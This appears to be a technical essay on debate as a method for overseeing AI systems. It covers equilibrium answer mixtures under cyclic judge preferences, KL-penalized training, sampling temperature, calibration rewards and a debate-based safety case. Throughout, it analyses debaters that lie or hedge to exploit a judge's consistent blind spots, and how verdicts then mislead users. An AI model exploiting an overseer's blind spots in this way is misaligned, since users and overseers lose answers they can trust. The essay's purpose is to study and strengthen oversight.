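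Let mᵢ be the probability of answer i in the mixture, and let Pᵢⱼ be the chance that i beats j, with Pᵢᵢ = 1/2. If both debaters draw from the mixture, the probability that i is the winning answer is

2mᵢ × Σⱼ mⱼPᵢⱼ.

The 2 is there because either debater may give i. (If both do, i wins for certain, and this case correctly contributes 2mᵢ × mᵢ × 1/2 = mᵢ².) The sum is i's win rate against the mixture. Every answer in the support has the same win rate against the mixture, and the mixture wins half the time against itself, so that rate is 1/2. The probability that i wins is therefore 2mᵢ × 1/2 = mᵢ, the same as the probability that a debater gives it.

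In the parser example, both debaters give the true answer in 1/9 of debates. In another 1/9, one gives the true answer and the other gives L1, and the true answer wins 80% of those. In 1/3, one gives the true answer and the other gives L2, and the true answer wins 40% of those. The true answer therefore wins 0.111 + 0.089 + 0.133 = 1/3 of all debates. A knockout tournament between many debaters would give the same result, since each round's winners have the same distribution as the original answers.

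The judge favors the truth before training reaches equilibrium. If the debaters gave each answer a third of the time, the truth would win 38% of debates. Training moves the debaters toward answers that win more than their share, until no answer does. The judge still prefers the truth to L1, but the debaters have offset this by giving L2 more often.

Brandl and Brandt (2021), in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, show how this balance can arise without planning. An urn contains balls labeled with options. A random voter draws two balls, picks the option they prefer as the winner, relabels the other ball to match and puts both back. Occasionally, someone relabels a random ball with a random option, so that no option disappears for good. If there are enough balls and random relabeling is rare, the winners' long-run frequencies come close to the equilibrium mixture of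 the game defined by the voters' majority margins. They suggest the same process could describe people who meet in pairs and try to convert each other, with the balls as people and the labels as their opinions.

Seeing both answers along with the verdict tells the user more than seeing the winning answer alone, but the winner may still not be the most probable answer. With rotating roles, A beats B in 80% of debates if the bug is in A, 60% if it is in B and 70% if it is in C. Because the judge favors A in every case, seeing A win should only lower the user's probability for B from 0.55 to 0.49, and B is still the best guess.

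Adding judges doesn't fix this either. If three independent judges with the same win rates decided by majority vote, L2 would beat the truth 65% of the time instead of 60%, and the truth's share of the equilibrium would rise only from 33% to 34%. Voting reduces random errors, but this judge's main error is a consistent preference for L2 over the truth.

### What judges infer in experiments

The calculations so far assume that someone knows the debaters' strategies. Judges in experiments don't. Researchers also usually assign one debater the true answer and the other a false one. An answer then carries no information by itself, so the judge has to learn from the arguments.

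In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about science fiction stories that the judge hadn't read. The debaters could show the judge short verified quotes. After every round, judges gave a probability for each answer. A logarithmic scoring rule rewarded accuracy, with a small penalty for each extra round. Judges were right in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies, in which a single expert argued for an answer that was false half the time.

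The judges' probabilities were also better calibrated in debates than in consultancies, with an average error in their final judgments of 11 percentage points rather than 17. But when they were at least 95% sure after a debate, they were right only 88% of the time. The average debate moved them by 0.09 bits per round, a little less than the 0.13 bits that a user who knows the equilibrium gets from one answer in the three-way cycle.

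Language models debated the same kind of question in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time, up from 60% without debate, and tended to be underconfident. On the 65% of questions where they were at least 75% confident, they were right 94% of the time. In both experiments, a judge's stated confidence helped predict whether the verdict was right, though it couldn't be taken at face value.

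These results are old, and they come from a setting that favors debate, since the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results in a larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people and collected more than 75,000 decisions from language models. The debates covered 100 claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three turns each, one for a true statement and the other for a false one. About half the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

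Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with consultancy was about 50%. A larger sample also included judges who later discussed the debate in groups. In that sample, judges who reported at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time. They were again overconfident, but their confidence still helped to identify the better verdicts.

The model judges, without any planted beliefs, gave mixed results:

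| Judge | Accuracy before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Gemma ended up near chance after reading arguments that included a correct argument for the true answer. Among people, a vote weighted by confidence did best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. No method of combining model judges significantly improved on the group's initial accuracy, though discussion after the debate helped panels of seven judges drawn from five different models.

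The table also shows why researchers need to measure what a judge believed before the debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 92% of the time without debate, so verdicts that are right 91% of the time after debate are not strong evidence that debate helps.

When a model chooses which answer to defend, its choice is evidence about which answer is correct, even before the argument starts. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) by letting one debater defend the answer it would have given if asked directly. That answer was right on 88% of questions about a text hidden from the judge, 84% of questions without a hidden text and 71% of questions with images. A judge could have matched these rates by accepting the model's choice every time.

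The real judges didn't have these figures. When the model argued alone, it usually persuaded them, whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent, they were much better at noticing a wrong choice but somewhat more likely to reject a right one. Whether the opponent improves accuracy overall therefore depends on how often the model is wrong. On the questions with a hidden text, where the model was wrong least often, judges did better without the opponent.

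The opponent in this experiment had to defend the other answer, so its disagreement was not evidence of what it believed. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a coding or logic problem, and a critic was free to agree or disagree with the solution. The critic improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models, mostly by helping the judge reject wrong solutions. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

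In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better at this, and judges checked the solution less often once they had a critic to summarize. So a second model's opinion can be good evidence only if that model knows more than the judge and is free to agree.

None of these experiments trained debaters against the judge until they reached an equilibrium, so the judges might do worse against debaters trained that way. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may have missed stronger strategies.

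### An error rate and a single answer

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Its central claim is that debate training limits the share of wrong answers to ε, and that continued training during deployment maintains that limit. The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers, so a wrong answer counts toward ε whether it is a mistake, a hedge or a lie.

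If ε is 1% and a question is drawn at random from the distribution the claim covers, the answer has at most a 1% chance of being wrong. This bound is useful to someone planning thousands of tasks, but much less useful to someone with one particular answer.

Suppose the agent reviews 10,000 programs, of which 200 contain a serious flaw. An error rate of 1% allows 100 wrong answers, and all 100 could be flawed programs that the agent calls "safe". The agent would still be right about 99% of the time when it says "safe", but it would miss half of the flawed programs. A user who has some other reason to suspect a program should therefore have much less than 99% confidence in a "safe" answer.

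If the agent makes no other errors, the same limit allows up to 1.5% of questions to be like the parser example, where two thirds of the answers are lies. The user couldn't tell from the answer to one of these questions that it had a 67% chance of being wrong.

The sketch treats each error as the worst action available to the agent, rather than assuming that errors are harmless or spread evenly. It then argues that so few bad actions can't cause a disaster, because the agent works in an isolated data center and the company regularly resets it. These measures protect the company from an accumulation of errors, but they don't make any particular answer more reliable.

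The sketch adds a stricter check for the agent's final research papers. A version of the model debates whether a paper is sound, and the company uses the paper only if it passes n separate debates. If a false paper had an independent 20% chance of passing each debate, its chance of passing five would be 0.03%. But if the judge has a fixed blind spot for the paper's error, the paper may pass all five. The check also rejects some good work, since a sound paper with an independent 90% chance of passing each debate would pass all five only 59% of the time.

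A user who has only one answer needs a limit on the chance of accepting it if it is false. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proves such a limit for a person who questions a single model. In the paper's example, an organizer checks a conference schedule for conflicts by picking one of its J requirements at random. If the schedule has a conflict, the check exposes it with probability at least 1/J, however persuasive the model is. Passing enough checks makes the claim credible without any assumption about how often the model lies. But someone has to find checks with a known chance of exposing an error and carry them out reliably.

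Li and colleagues get their guarantee for each individual question in a similar way. Suppose Alice claims that most published papers support an assumption, and counts two thirds of them as supporting it. If most papers don't support it, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks one at random from the two thirds she counted and has at least a 1/4 chance of finding an error. After ten independent picks, a false claim has at most a 6% chance of surviving, provided the human verdict on each paper is correct. The randomness is in Bob's choice of what to check, so Alice can't prepare for it, and the user doesn't have to guess what Alice's answer conceals.

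## Correcting the reading for regularized training

The calculations so far assume that debaters are rewarded only for winning. Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually also penalize the model for diverging from its starting version. This penalty changes how often a debater gives each answer, and therefore what a random answer means.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* why developers want the KL penalty. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the single text with the highest reward, even if the reward is exactly right. Models trained without the penalty lose fluency and variety.

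### The best response under a penalty

The model that training starts from is the reference policy. Let rᵢ be the probability that it gives answer i, and qᵢ the probability that the trained debater does. Let uᵢ be the expected payoff of answer i against the current opponent, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Under KL regularization, the debater maximizes

Σqu − τ × Σq ln(q/r).

The first sum is the debater's expected payoff. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its answer probabilities from the reference policy's, and τ sets the strength of the penalty.

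The solution is

qᵢ = rᵢ × exp(uᵢ/τ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, call this solution q* and solve it for the payoff, which gives uᵢ = τ ln(q*ᵢ/rᵢ) + τ ln Z. With this in place of u, the debater's objective becomes

τ ln Z − τ × Σq ln(q/q*).

The debater controls only the second term, which is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it is never negative and is zero only when q = q*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for language model agents in general.

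Every answer that the reference policy allows therefore keeps some probability. Since payoffs lie between −1 and 1, answer i keeps at least rᵢ × exp(−2/τ), which is about 2% of its original probability when τ = 0.5. This bound is one source of the minimum probability that Xie and colleagues assume in their lemma on defensive mixing. A debater trained with a penalty will mix with any judge, so mixing no longer shows that the judge's preferences form a cycle, or even that the judge makes mistakes.

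### Two answers

Suppose there are two answers, and the first beats the second by a win margin of m. If the opponent gives the first answer with probability x, the first answer earns (1 − x)m and the second earns −xm. The difference is m whatever x is, so

ln(q₁/q₂) = ln(r₁/r₂) + m/τ.

The left side is the log-odds of the debater's two answers. It equals the log-odds under the reference policy plus a term from the game, m/τ.

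Suppose a debater knows the bug is in the parser, and the judge picks the parser over the driver in 80% of debates, so the margin is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With τ = 0.3 and a reference policy that gives both answers equally often, the log-odds are 0.6/0.3 = 2, so the debater says "parser" 88% of the time. Without the regularization penalty, it would always say "parser".

The other 12% is left over from the reference policy, because the penalty for moving away from that policy outweighs what the debater would gain by dropping the false answer completely. None of the three readings fits it well. The debater isn't unsure, and it isn't hedging, since it would win more often without the false answer. We could call it lying, since the debater believes the answer is false, but the debater gains nothing in the game by lying.

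Without a penalty, the 60/40 split between the parser and the driver could come only from a tie or unfinished training, but with a penalty it has many possible causes. If the reference policy is even, the split implies that the parser wins 56% of debates at τ = 0.3 and 70% at τ = 1. If the reference policy gave "parser" a probability of 90%, the same split at τ = 0.3 implies that the *driver* wins 77% of debates.

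The value of τ also depends on how the developer scores a debate. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, every difference in payoff is half as large as in the formulas here, so a penalty of 0.3 has the same effect as a penalty of 0.6 in those formulas.

### When the split matches the debater's credence

A penalty can make an unsure debater mix, which the game alone gave it no reason to do. Suppose the debater has credence p in the parser and 1 − p in the driver, and the judge always finds the truth. The expected win margin is then 2p − 1. With an even reference policy, the debater's answers match its credences only if

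τ = (2p − 1) / ln(p/(1 − p)).

This value depends on p, so a single τ can't give an exact match on every question. The last column below shows what the debater does if τ is always 0.4.

| Credence in the parser | τ needed for a match | Says "parser" at τ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.49 | 62% |
| 0.70 | 0.47 | 73% |
| 0.80 | 0.43 | 82% |
| 0.90 | 0.36 | 88% |
| 0.99 | 0.21 | 92% |

The match at τ = 0.4 is close for credences up to 0.9, with an error of at most about three percentage points. It gets worse near certainty, where the debater still sometimes gives an answer that it considers almost impossible. A user who hears the less frequent answer can't tell whether the debater has real doubts or is certain of the other answer and gives this one only because of the penalty.

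With three answers, there may be no single τ that makes the debater's probabilities match its credences, even on one question. If its credences are 0.7 for the parser, 0.2 for the driver and 0.1 for the chip, matching the ratio between the parser and the driver requires a τ of 0.40, but matching the ratio between the driver and the chip requires 0.14.

A different payoff solves this problem. Let Lᵢ be the probability of the available evidence if answer i is true, and let answer i earn ln(Lᵢ/Lⱼ) against answer j. The opponent's part of this payoff is the same whatever the debater says, so it drops out, and

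qᵢ ∝ rᵢ × Lᵢ^(1/τ).

If τ = 1 and the reference policy is a calibrated prior, this is Bayes' rule, and the debater gives each answer with the probability it should assign to that answer. Suppose the three locations are equally likely beforehand and the likelihoods of a crash log given each location are in the ratio 7 : 2 : 1. The debater then names the locations 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. At τ = 0.5 the split would be 91/7/2, which is overconfident, and at τ = 2 it would be 52/28/20.

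A designer can get nearly the same payoff from the judge. Shi and colleagues point out that if the payoff is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's wins to its losses, and raters follow the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, the game reduces to ordinary training from human feedback. Their theorem that no smooth payoff makes players match a target distribution covers only games without a penalty, so it doesn't apply once one is added. With this payoff, an even reference policy and τ = 1, unsure debaters would sample answers exactly in proportion to their credences if the judge finds the truth and we count only debates in which one of the two answers is true.

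Ordinary debate training doesn't use this reward. It gives 1 or −1 for each debate, which averages out to the win margin, not the logarithm. To use the logarithm, the designer would first have to estimate the win rate for each pair of answers, and cap the reward for an answer that never loses. The reference policy also has to give every answer the same probability. If it already gives the answers 70/20/10 because the model has read the crash log, the reward counts the same evidence again, and the debater ends up at 91/7/2.

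### Penalized training as Bayesian inference

The match with Bayes' rule is a special case of the main claim by Korbak and colleagues, who argue that training with a KL penalty updates a belief, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In their example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With a penalty strength of 1, the trained model produces each text with the probability that the original model would have written it, given that the text is inoffensive.

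This is a true posterior only if the reward is a log probability and the penalty strength is 1. Korbak and colleagues add that a different strength can be absorbed into the reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly says that a strong penalty means a modest update, while a weak one means treating the reward as close to absolute truth.

A debate reward can formally meet these conditions and still give the wrong posterior. Subtracting a constant from every payoff doesn't change the best response, so a designer can always make the payoffs negative and interpret them as log probabilities. But they are then log probabilities of something like "this answer does well before this judge". A debater that updates on that event learns which answers win, and it gives each answer with the probability that the answer is true only if the judge's win rates contain the right amount of evidence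 about the truth.

Another problem is that Bayes' rule treats the evidence as fixed, but in a debate an answer's payoff can depend on what the opponent says, and the opponent is training too. In the three-way cycle, blaming the chip works well against a debater that blames the parser and badly against one that blames the driver. The result is an equilibrium between two changing policies, which a single Bayesian update doesn't describe.

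Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view gives little guidance on settings such as the penalty strength τ. Developers choose τ to keep training stable and the text readable, and have no reason to choose the value that would make a debater's answers calibrated.

### The three-way cycle with a penalty

In the parser example, the truth T beats L1 (the driver) by 0.6, L1 beats L2 (the memory chip) by 0.4, and L2 beats T by 0.2. Now train both debaters with τ = 0.5 and a reference policy that gives each answer a third of the time. In equilibrium, each debater's probabilities must be the regularized best response to the other's. The formula for two answers carries over, with the difference in expected payoff in place of m:

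- ln(T/L1) = 0.6 × (1 − 2 × L2) / τ
- ln(T/L2) = (1.2 × L1 − 0.2) / τ

Solving these numerically gives 0.41 for T, 0.27 for L1 and 0.32 for L2. The debaters now give the true answer more often than either lie.

| τ | T (parser) | L1 (driver) | L2 (chip) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 38% | 16% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 41% | 16% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 44% | 20% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 27% | 32% |
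| 1 | 38% | 30% | 32% |
| Very large | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The true answer does best at a moderate penalty. L1 is the only answer that beats L2, and a moderate penalty keeps the debater choosing L1 often enough to limit how often it chooses L2. A very strong penalty far outweighs the game's payoffs.

When the truth is unbeaten, the penalty lowers the probability that the debater gives it. The next table varies how often L2 beats T and holds the other two win rates fixed.

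| L2 beats T in | Truth's share, no penalty | Truth's share, τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 49% of debates | 100% | 47% |
| 51% | 39% | 46% |
| 60% | 33% | 41% |
| 80% | 25% | 31% |

The jump at 50% has disappeared. A debater whose judge barely favors the truth now behaves almost exactly like one whose judge barely favors the lie, so we can no longer tell from its answers which judge it had.

In the version of the example where the roles rotate with the truth, the penalty changes the user's best guess after hearing A from B to A. The user should now assign 0.41 to A, 0.32 to B and 0.27 to C. A user who takes answers at face value is right 41% of the time, up from 33%. A user who knows the equilibrium now makes the same guess, so their accuracy falls from 50% to 41%. One answer removes only 0.02 bits of uncertainty, down from 0.13, because the penalty makes the debater behave more similarly in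 all three worlds.

Several tests from earlier sections also need correcting. Answers in the mixture no longer win equally often. The true answer wins 55% of its debates against this opponent, L2 wins 49% and L1 wins 44%. Running the debate and using the winning answer therefore now helps a little. The winning answer is true in 45% of all debates, while each debater gives the true answer in only 41% of runs.

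The test of changing the judge can even give the opposite result. When the truth's win rate over L1 rises from 80% to 90%, a debater playing the pure hedge says "parser" less often (29% instead of 33%), but with τ = 0.5 it says "parser" more often (43% instead of 41%). Researchers who looked for the drop would wrongly conclude that the debater wasn't hedging. They need to know τ so they can compare the change with the regularized equilibrium.

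### If the reference policy moves

All this assumes a fixed reference policy. In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) study the same penalty in games such as Battleship, where players can't see everything. They call the reference strategy a magnet. A fixed magnet changes the game's equilibrium, and they prove that the two players' total divergence from the magnet is at most ε/η, where η is the strength of the penalty and ε measures how much a perfect opponent could gain against the magnet.

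So the bound allows the trained debater to move far from the reference policy only if that policy is easy to beat.

Kubicek and colleagues also note that the penalty's effect on the equilibrium disappears if training slowly moves the magnet along with the players or gradually weakens the penalty. Players then approach an equilibrium of the original game. In the parser example, a developer who regularly replaced the reference policy with the latest debater would restore the mixture of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, even though every training step used a penalty of τ = 0.5.

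According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, explicit penalties often change little in practice compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. A debater trained without a penalty may therefore also look like a regularized one because its developer stopped early, and in that case its effective τ will not be listed in any configuration file.

### The consensus game

Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023) found in *The Consensus Game* that a regularized equilibrium can be a useful way to pick an answer. They started from an inconsistency in language models. A model may give one answer to a question, then output "no" when asked whether that answer is correct.

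Their game has two players built from the same model. A coin toss decides whether the generator is told to give a correct or an incorrect answer from a fixed list. The discriminator sees the answer and guesses which instruction the generator received. Both players earn 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise.

The generator and discriminator can win this game without telling the truth. Asked where Barack Obama was born, the generator could say "Nairobi" whenever it is supposed to be correct and "Honolulu" whenever it is supposed to be incorrect. If the discriminator interprets the answers the same way, they win every time, and neither gains by changing alone. Jacob and colleagues rule out such arrangements with a KL penalty that keeps each player close to the model's initial probabilities. The players then adjust to each other over 5,000 rounds, without changing the model's weights, and the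 output is the top-ranked answer in the resulting equilibrium.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard grade-school science questions, this raised the accuracy of LLaMA-7B from 47.3% to 58.3%. LLaMA-65B, a model about nine times as large, scored 56.0%. On other tests the gains were smaller or absent. For LLaMA-7B on the MMLU exam questions, asking the model to rate each answer did slightly better than the game (40.4% against 39.9%). On a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers, LLaMA-13B scored 61.1% with the game and 69.2% with plain ratings, though the game reached 70.6% with other penalty strengths. On school math problems, the game roughly tied with a majority vote over 20 samples.

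The success on ARC-Challenge suggests that the reference policy can supply the connection to the truth that a game lacks. But the consensus game is cooperative, so neither player has a reason to hedge or to exploit the other. Jacob and colleagues used the equilibrium only to rank answers, so we can't infer from their results whether its probabilities are calibrated. The models they used are also very weak by current standards, and a stronger model may have less inconsistency to remove.

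Zhang, Zang and Kainz (2024), in *Truth or Deceit?*, object that a game of this kind has too many equilibria. In their variant, both players rank the answers and win if their rankings agree, so n answers give n! equilibria, one for each ranking. They add a penalty for differences between the two players' probabilities and again start the players from the model's own beliefs. LLaMA-13B then scored 78.1%, against 76.6% for PaLM-540B. The PaLM figure is its score on the easier ARC questions, where the consensus game had reached 76.4%. Their changes add little accuracy on those questions, and which equilibrium the players reach still depends on where they start.

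In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained one model to slip errors into correct math solutions and another to catch them, using a KL penalty and a bonus for randomness for both. When the trained checker guided other models' solutions, their accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher than with a checker trained by the best earlier method.

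Juneja and colleagues argue that the penalty gives their game a single equilibrium, which suitable training methods approach quickly. This is right for a zero-sum game such as debate, because the two players' interests cancel out exactly and the penalty then singles out one equilibrium. Their own game isn't zero-sum, so the argument needs a penalty strong enough to outweigh the interaction between the players. They don't claim to find the equilibrium in practice. If a debate has a single equilibrium, the debater's answer frequencies have specific predicted values, which researchers can compare with what they observe.

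### Do answer frequencies match accuracy?

Researchers can test whether a debater starts from a calibrated prior. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They compared how often the most common answer appeared with how often it was right. On questions where a calibrated model gives its most common answer in 70% of samples, that answer should be right 70% of the time.

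They ran more than 650 of these comparisons, on trivia and math, with models of about half a billion to 70 billion parameters. Models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated in nearly every case when they answered directly, and small models were as well calibrated as large ones.

Nakkiran and colleagues trace this to pretraining, which rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data. They argue that the match extends to the meanings of whole answers as long as the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed across those meanings.

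This calibration often fails in the kinds of model developers would use as debaters. Models trained further to follow instructions were often overconfident. In one family of Mistral models, the pretrained version and a version fine-tuned on example conversations were fairly well calibrated, but a version then trained on human preferences was not.

Answer frequencies also stopped matching accuracy when pretrained models reasoned step by step before answering. On school math problems, these models were underconfident: their most common answer was almost always right but made up much less than 100% of the samples. A user who read those frequencies as credences would see doubt about an answer that was almost certainly correct.

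A debater needs to follow instructions and will probably reason before it answers, so its reference policy is likely to be miscalibrated before the first debate. The clean Bayesian case requires a calibrated prior and a log-likelihood reward, and neither condition would then hold.

### The effect of sampling temperature

After training, whoever runs the model chooses a sampling temperature, which makes its output more or less varied. For a one-word answer, a temperature of s divides the log-odds by s. The debater that says "parser" 88% of the time at temperature 1 says it 97% of the time at 0.6 and 73% of the time at 2. (For longer answers the effect is less regular, because the model draws each piece of text separately.)

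Recommended settings differ between models. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) followed the developers' advice for each model it tested, using a temperature of 0.6 for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and 1.0 for another model. The Olmo settings also include a cutoff that keeps only the most likely options needed to reach a total probability of 95%. Applied to the 88/12 mixture, Olmo's temperature would raise "parser" to 97%, and the cutoff would then remove "driver", so the user would get the same answer every time.

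At temperature zero, the model always gives its most likely answer. In the three-way cycle, the debater trained without a penalty would then always blame the memory chip, while the one trained with τ = 0.5 would always tell the truth. The most likely answer changes at a τ of about 0.11.

Temperature can change how often a model gives the same answer without changing its accuracy. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. They sampled ten forecasts for each of 296 questions at each of ten temperatures. As the temperature rose from 0.2, the lowest tested, to about 1.6, the share of the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%. Accuracy stayed at about 37%, and the model's stated confidence stayed near 50%.

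Anyone who took the share of the most common answer as the model's credence could therefore get almost any figure between 30% and 66% by changing the temperature. At some temperature that figure would equal the accuracy, but only by coincidence. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* likewise found that expected accuracy was stable across temperatures for three models on three sets of questions.

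The best temperature for reading confidence from samples probably has to be found by experiment. For language models acting as judges, *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) measured the largest calibration errors at temperature 0 and, for most models, the smallest at about 0.7.

Reasoning can act like a lower temperature too. Sarfati and colleagues compared the answer probabilities of a larger forecaster from the same family before and after it reasoned. Reasoning concentrated probability on the leading answer for two thirds of questions, but raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the model's immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it just 4% of the time. So a debater that gives one answer in 95% of runs after long reasoning may have only slightly better grounds for it than one that gives it in 70% of runs without reasoning.

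### Rewarding calibration directly

Instead of hoping that answer frequencies come out right, developers can train the model to state its confidence and reward it for accuracy. Damani and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology describe such a method in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and its reward is

correct − (c − correct)²,

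where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model's credence in its answer is p, the expected reward works out to

p² − (c − p)².

The model does best by stating c = p, as under the quadratic rule for debaters. It also does best by giving the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, because that makes p² largest.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a logarithmic penalty, though also proper, would let a model gain from wrong answers. If the model's best guess has a credence of 0.5, an honest report scores −0.19 on average under the logarithmic rule. The model could score 0 instead by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. By this calculation, a deliberately wrong answer scores higher than any best guess with a credence below about 0.65. This never happens under the quadratic rule, because an honest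 report with credence p scores p² on average, which can't be negative.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* found that this training substantially improved calibration and kept accuracy high, including on kinds of questions not used in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, made calibration worse.

Sarfati and colleagues tried a related method that trains the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, since the two goals can conflict. On competition math problems, the trained model's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.125 after they rescaled its stated confidence. The best result for the original model, without reading its internal activations, was 0.27. The improvement is clear, but an average gap of 12.5 percentage points is still large for a user who depends on one answer.

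These methods need known correct answers, but debate is meant to work without them. A KL penalty would also add noise to the stated confidence. If the reference policy is equally likely to state any confidence, the best response spreads the model's statements around p in a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(τ/2), cut off at 0 and 1. This standard deviation is 0.07 for τ = 0.01 and 0.22 for τ = 0.1. The penalty must therefore be weak compared with the calibration reward, or users will have to average many statements.

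Developers can also train a model to sample more accurately. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned 12 models to draw from distributions described in the prompt. Before this training, Qwen3 models of all sizes sampled at rates far from the requested probabilities, and the 14-billion-parameter model was no closer than the 0.6-billion-parameter one. A debater with this skill could sample faithfully from its credences, but it would first have to work out what they are, and it could then state them instead.

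### What a judge needs to know

To work back from a debater's answers to the game behind them, a judge needs the penalty strength τ, the reference policy and the sampling temperature s. For two answers,

m = τ × (s × observed log-odds − reference log-odds).

Suppose a debater says "parser" in 88% of runs, so the observed log-odds are 2, and τ is 0.3. At temperature 1 with an even reference policy, the margin is 0.6, and the parser wins 80% of debates. If the developer sampled at temperature 0.6, the margin is 0.36 and the parser wins 68%. If, in addition, the reference policy said "parser" 80% of the time before debate training, the margin is −0.06. The judge then slightly prefers the driver, and the debater says "parser" so often only because of its starting point and the low temperature.

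A user of a finished system usually knows none of these three numbers. The developer knows the temperature and the nominal τ, and can measure the reference policy by asking the original model the same question many times. The effective τ is harder to find if training stopped early or the reference policy changed. Researchers can estimate it by checking how strongly the debater's log-odds respond to differences in expected payoff on questions where they have measured the win rates.

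Even a perfect correction recovers only the payoffs the debater faced. The user still has to find out whether those payoffs reflect the debater's credences or the judge's mistakes.

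## Choosing rules under which uncertainty is stated

A designer can avoid much of this backward reasoning by choosing rules that reward debaters for stating their uncertainty. Several such rules exist, and each changes the debaters' mixture differently.

### Letting a debater say "we can't tell"

The simplest change is to let debaters plead ignorance, as Irving and colleagues suggest, as long as they can defend the plea. On the vacation question, Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To beat her, Bob would have to show an advantage of Bali that clearly isn't offset by any advantage of Alaska.

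Their board game example makes the test exact. Two debaters have 100 moves to settle who wins the game under best play, and Alice says the game will run too long to tell. They then play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the debate could settle the question. Otherwise, Alice has shown that the result depends on lines of play too long for this debate. Alice has to reach a long game against an opponent trying to avoid one, so she can't just point out that long games exist. In Go, for example, there are artificial games of more than 10^47 moves, but professional games rarely last more than 400.

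In the parser example, suppose "we can't tell" beats each of the two lies in 70% of debates. The equilibrium then depends on how well it does against the truth:

| "We can't tell" beats T in | T (parser) | L1 (driver) | L2 (chip) | "We can't tell" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not allowed | 33% | 17% | 50% | – |
| 20% of debates | 33% | 0% | 50% | 17% |
| 40% | 50% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 49% | 65% | 0% | 3% | 32% |
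| 51% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The only answer that beats the parser, which is the true answer, is the chip. A fairly strong plea of ignorance protects the truth because it beats the chip. But at 51% no answer beats the plea, so both debaters say "we can't tell" every time, although both know where the bug is.

Irving and colleagues recognize that debate is useless if the best strategy is to argue that nobody can ever be certain of anything. A designer would notice if debaters kept saying they didn't know. A debater that gives a definite answer when it should have said it didn't know is harder to notice if its opponent can't win by pointing this out.

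The judge also needs a rule for claims that nobody challenges. An opponent's silence is evidence for a claim only if the opponent had a chance to object. If a claim goes unchallenged with ten steps left, the judge can assume it would have survived a ten-step debate, but with no steps left the judge can rely only on how plausible the claim looks. Near the end of a debate, the judge should therefore prefer "I suspect the parser" to "it is definitely the parser", unless the evidence is already clear.

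### Stating confidence in each step

In the debates that Irving and colleagues propose, a debater can win by refuting just one of its opponent's points. This keeps debates short, but it disadvantages arguments that combine several weak clues. If Alice blames the parser for a crash because it changed last week and sometimes fails on unusual input, Bob can truthfully reply that many programs change without crashing.

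The proposed remedy is to let debaters state their confidence. Alice can then say that the recent change makes the parser only slightly more likely, and she doesn't need to vary her answer to convey doubt. Bob has to show that she overstated the clue, not just that it is weak.

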